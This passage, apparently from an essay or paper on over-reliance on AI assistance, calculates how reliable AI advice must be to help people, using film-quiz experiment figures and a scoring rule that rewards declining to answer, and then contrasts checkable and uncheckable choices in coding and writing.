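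It can also be extended to cases in which saying "I don't know" is better than being wrong. In the last film experiment, without money at stake, unaided people got 27% of the questions right, declined 35% and got the other 38% wrong. People who saw the AI's advice got 7% right, declined 1% and got 92% wrong. Suppose that with correct advice they would have got 90% right and 10% wrong. If only correct answers count, the AI helps when it is right more than

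(27 − 7) / (90 − 7) ≈ 24%

of the time. Now give each correct answer one point, take a point away for each wrong one, and give nothing for declining. Over 100 questions, unaided people score −11, people with wrong advice score −85 and people with correct advice would score 80. The break-even reliability becomes

(−11 + 85) / (80 + 85) ≈ 45%

It nearly doubles because people using the AI stopped declining to answer, a habit that had kept them from giving many wrong answers. A programmer who would otherwise have asked a colleague about password storage loses the same protection if an assistant gives her a plausible answer.

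None of these numbers exists for an opinion on the death penalty. One could try counting how often the final text matches what the writer would have said after thinking about it, but if the suggestions influence her thinking, they also change that standard.

This makes it easier to show over-reliance in coding than in writing, but both tasks include some choices that can be checked and some that can't. The tenant can check whether her lease contains the clause that her email cites. The programmer can test whether the website rejects a photo above the size limit, but she can't find out by testing what the limit should be. For choices that can't be checked, researchers can still measure how much the software influences people, but to judge whether that influence is harmful, they would also need to know how the influence works. Landes and colleagues distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons,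 which can improve a person's understanding, from simply deferring to the AI, which can prevent the person from gaining any.
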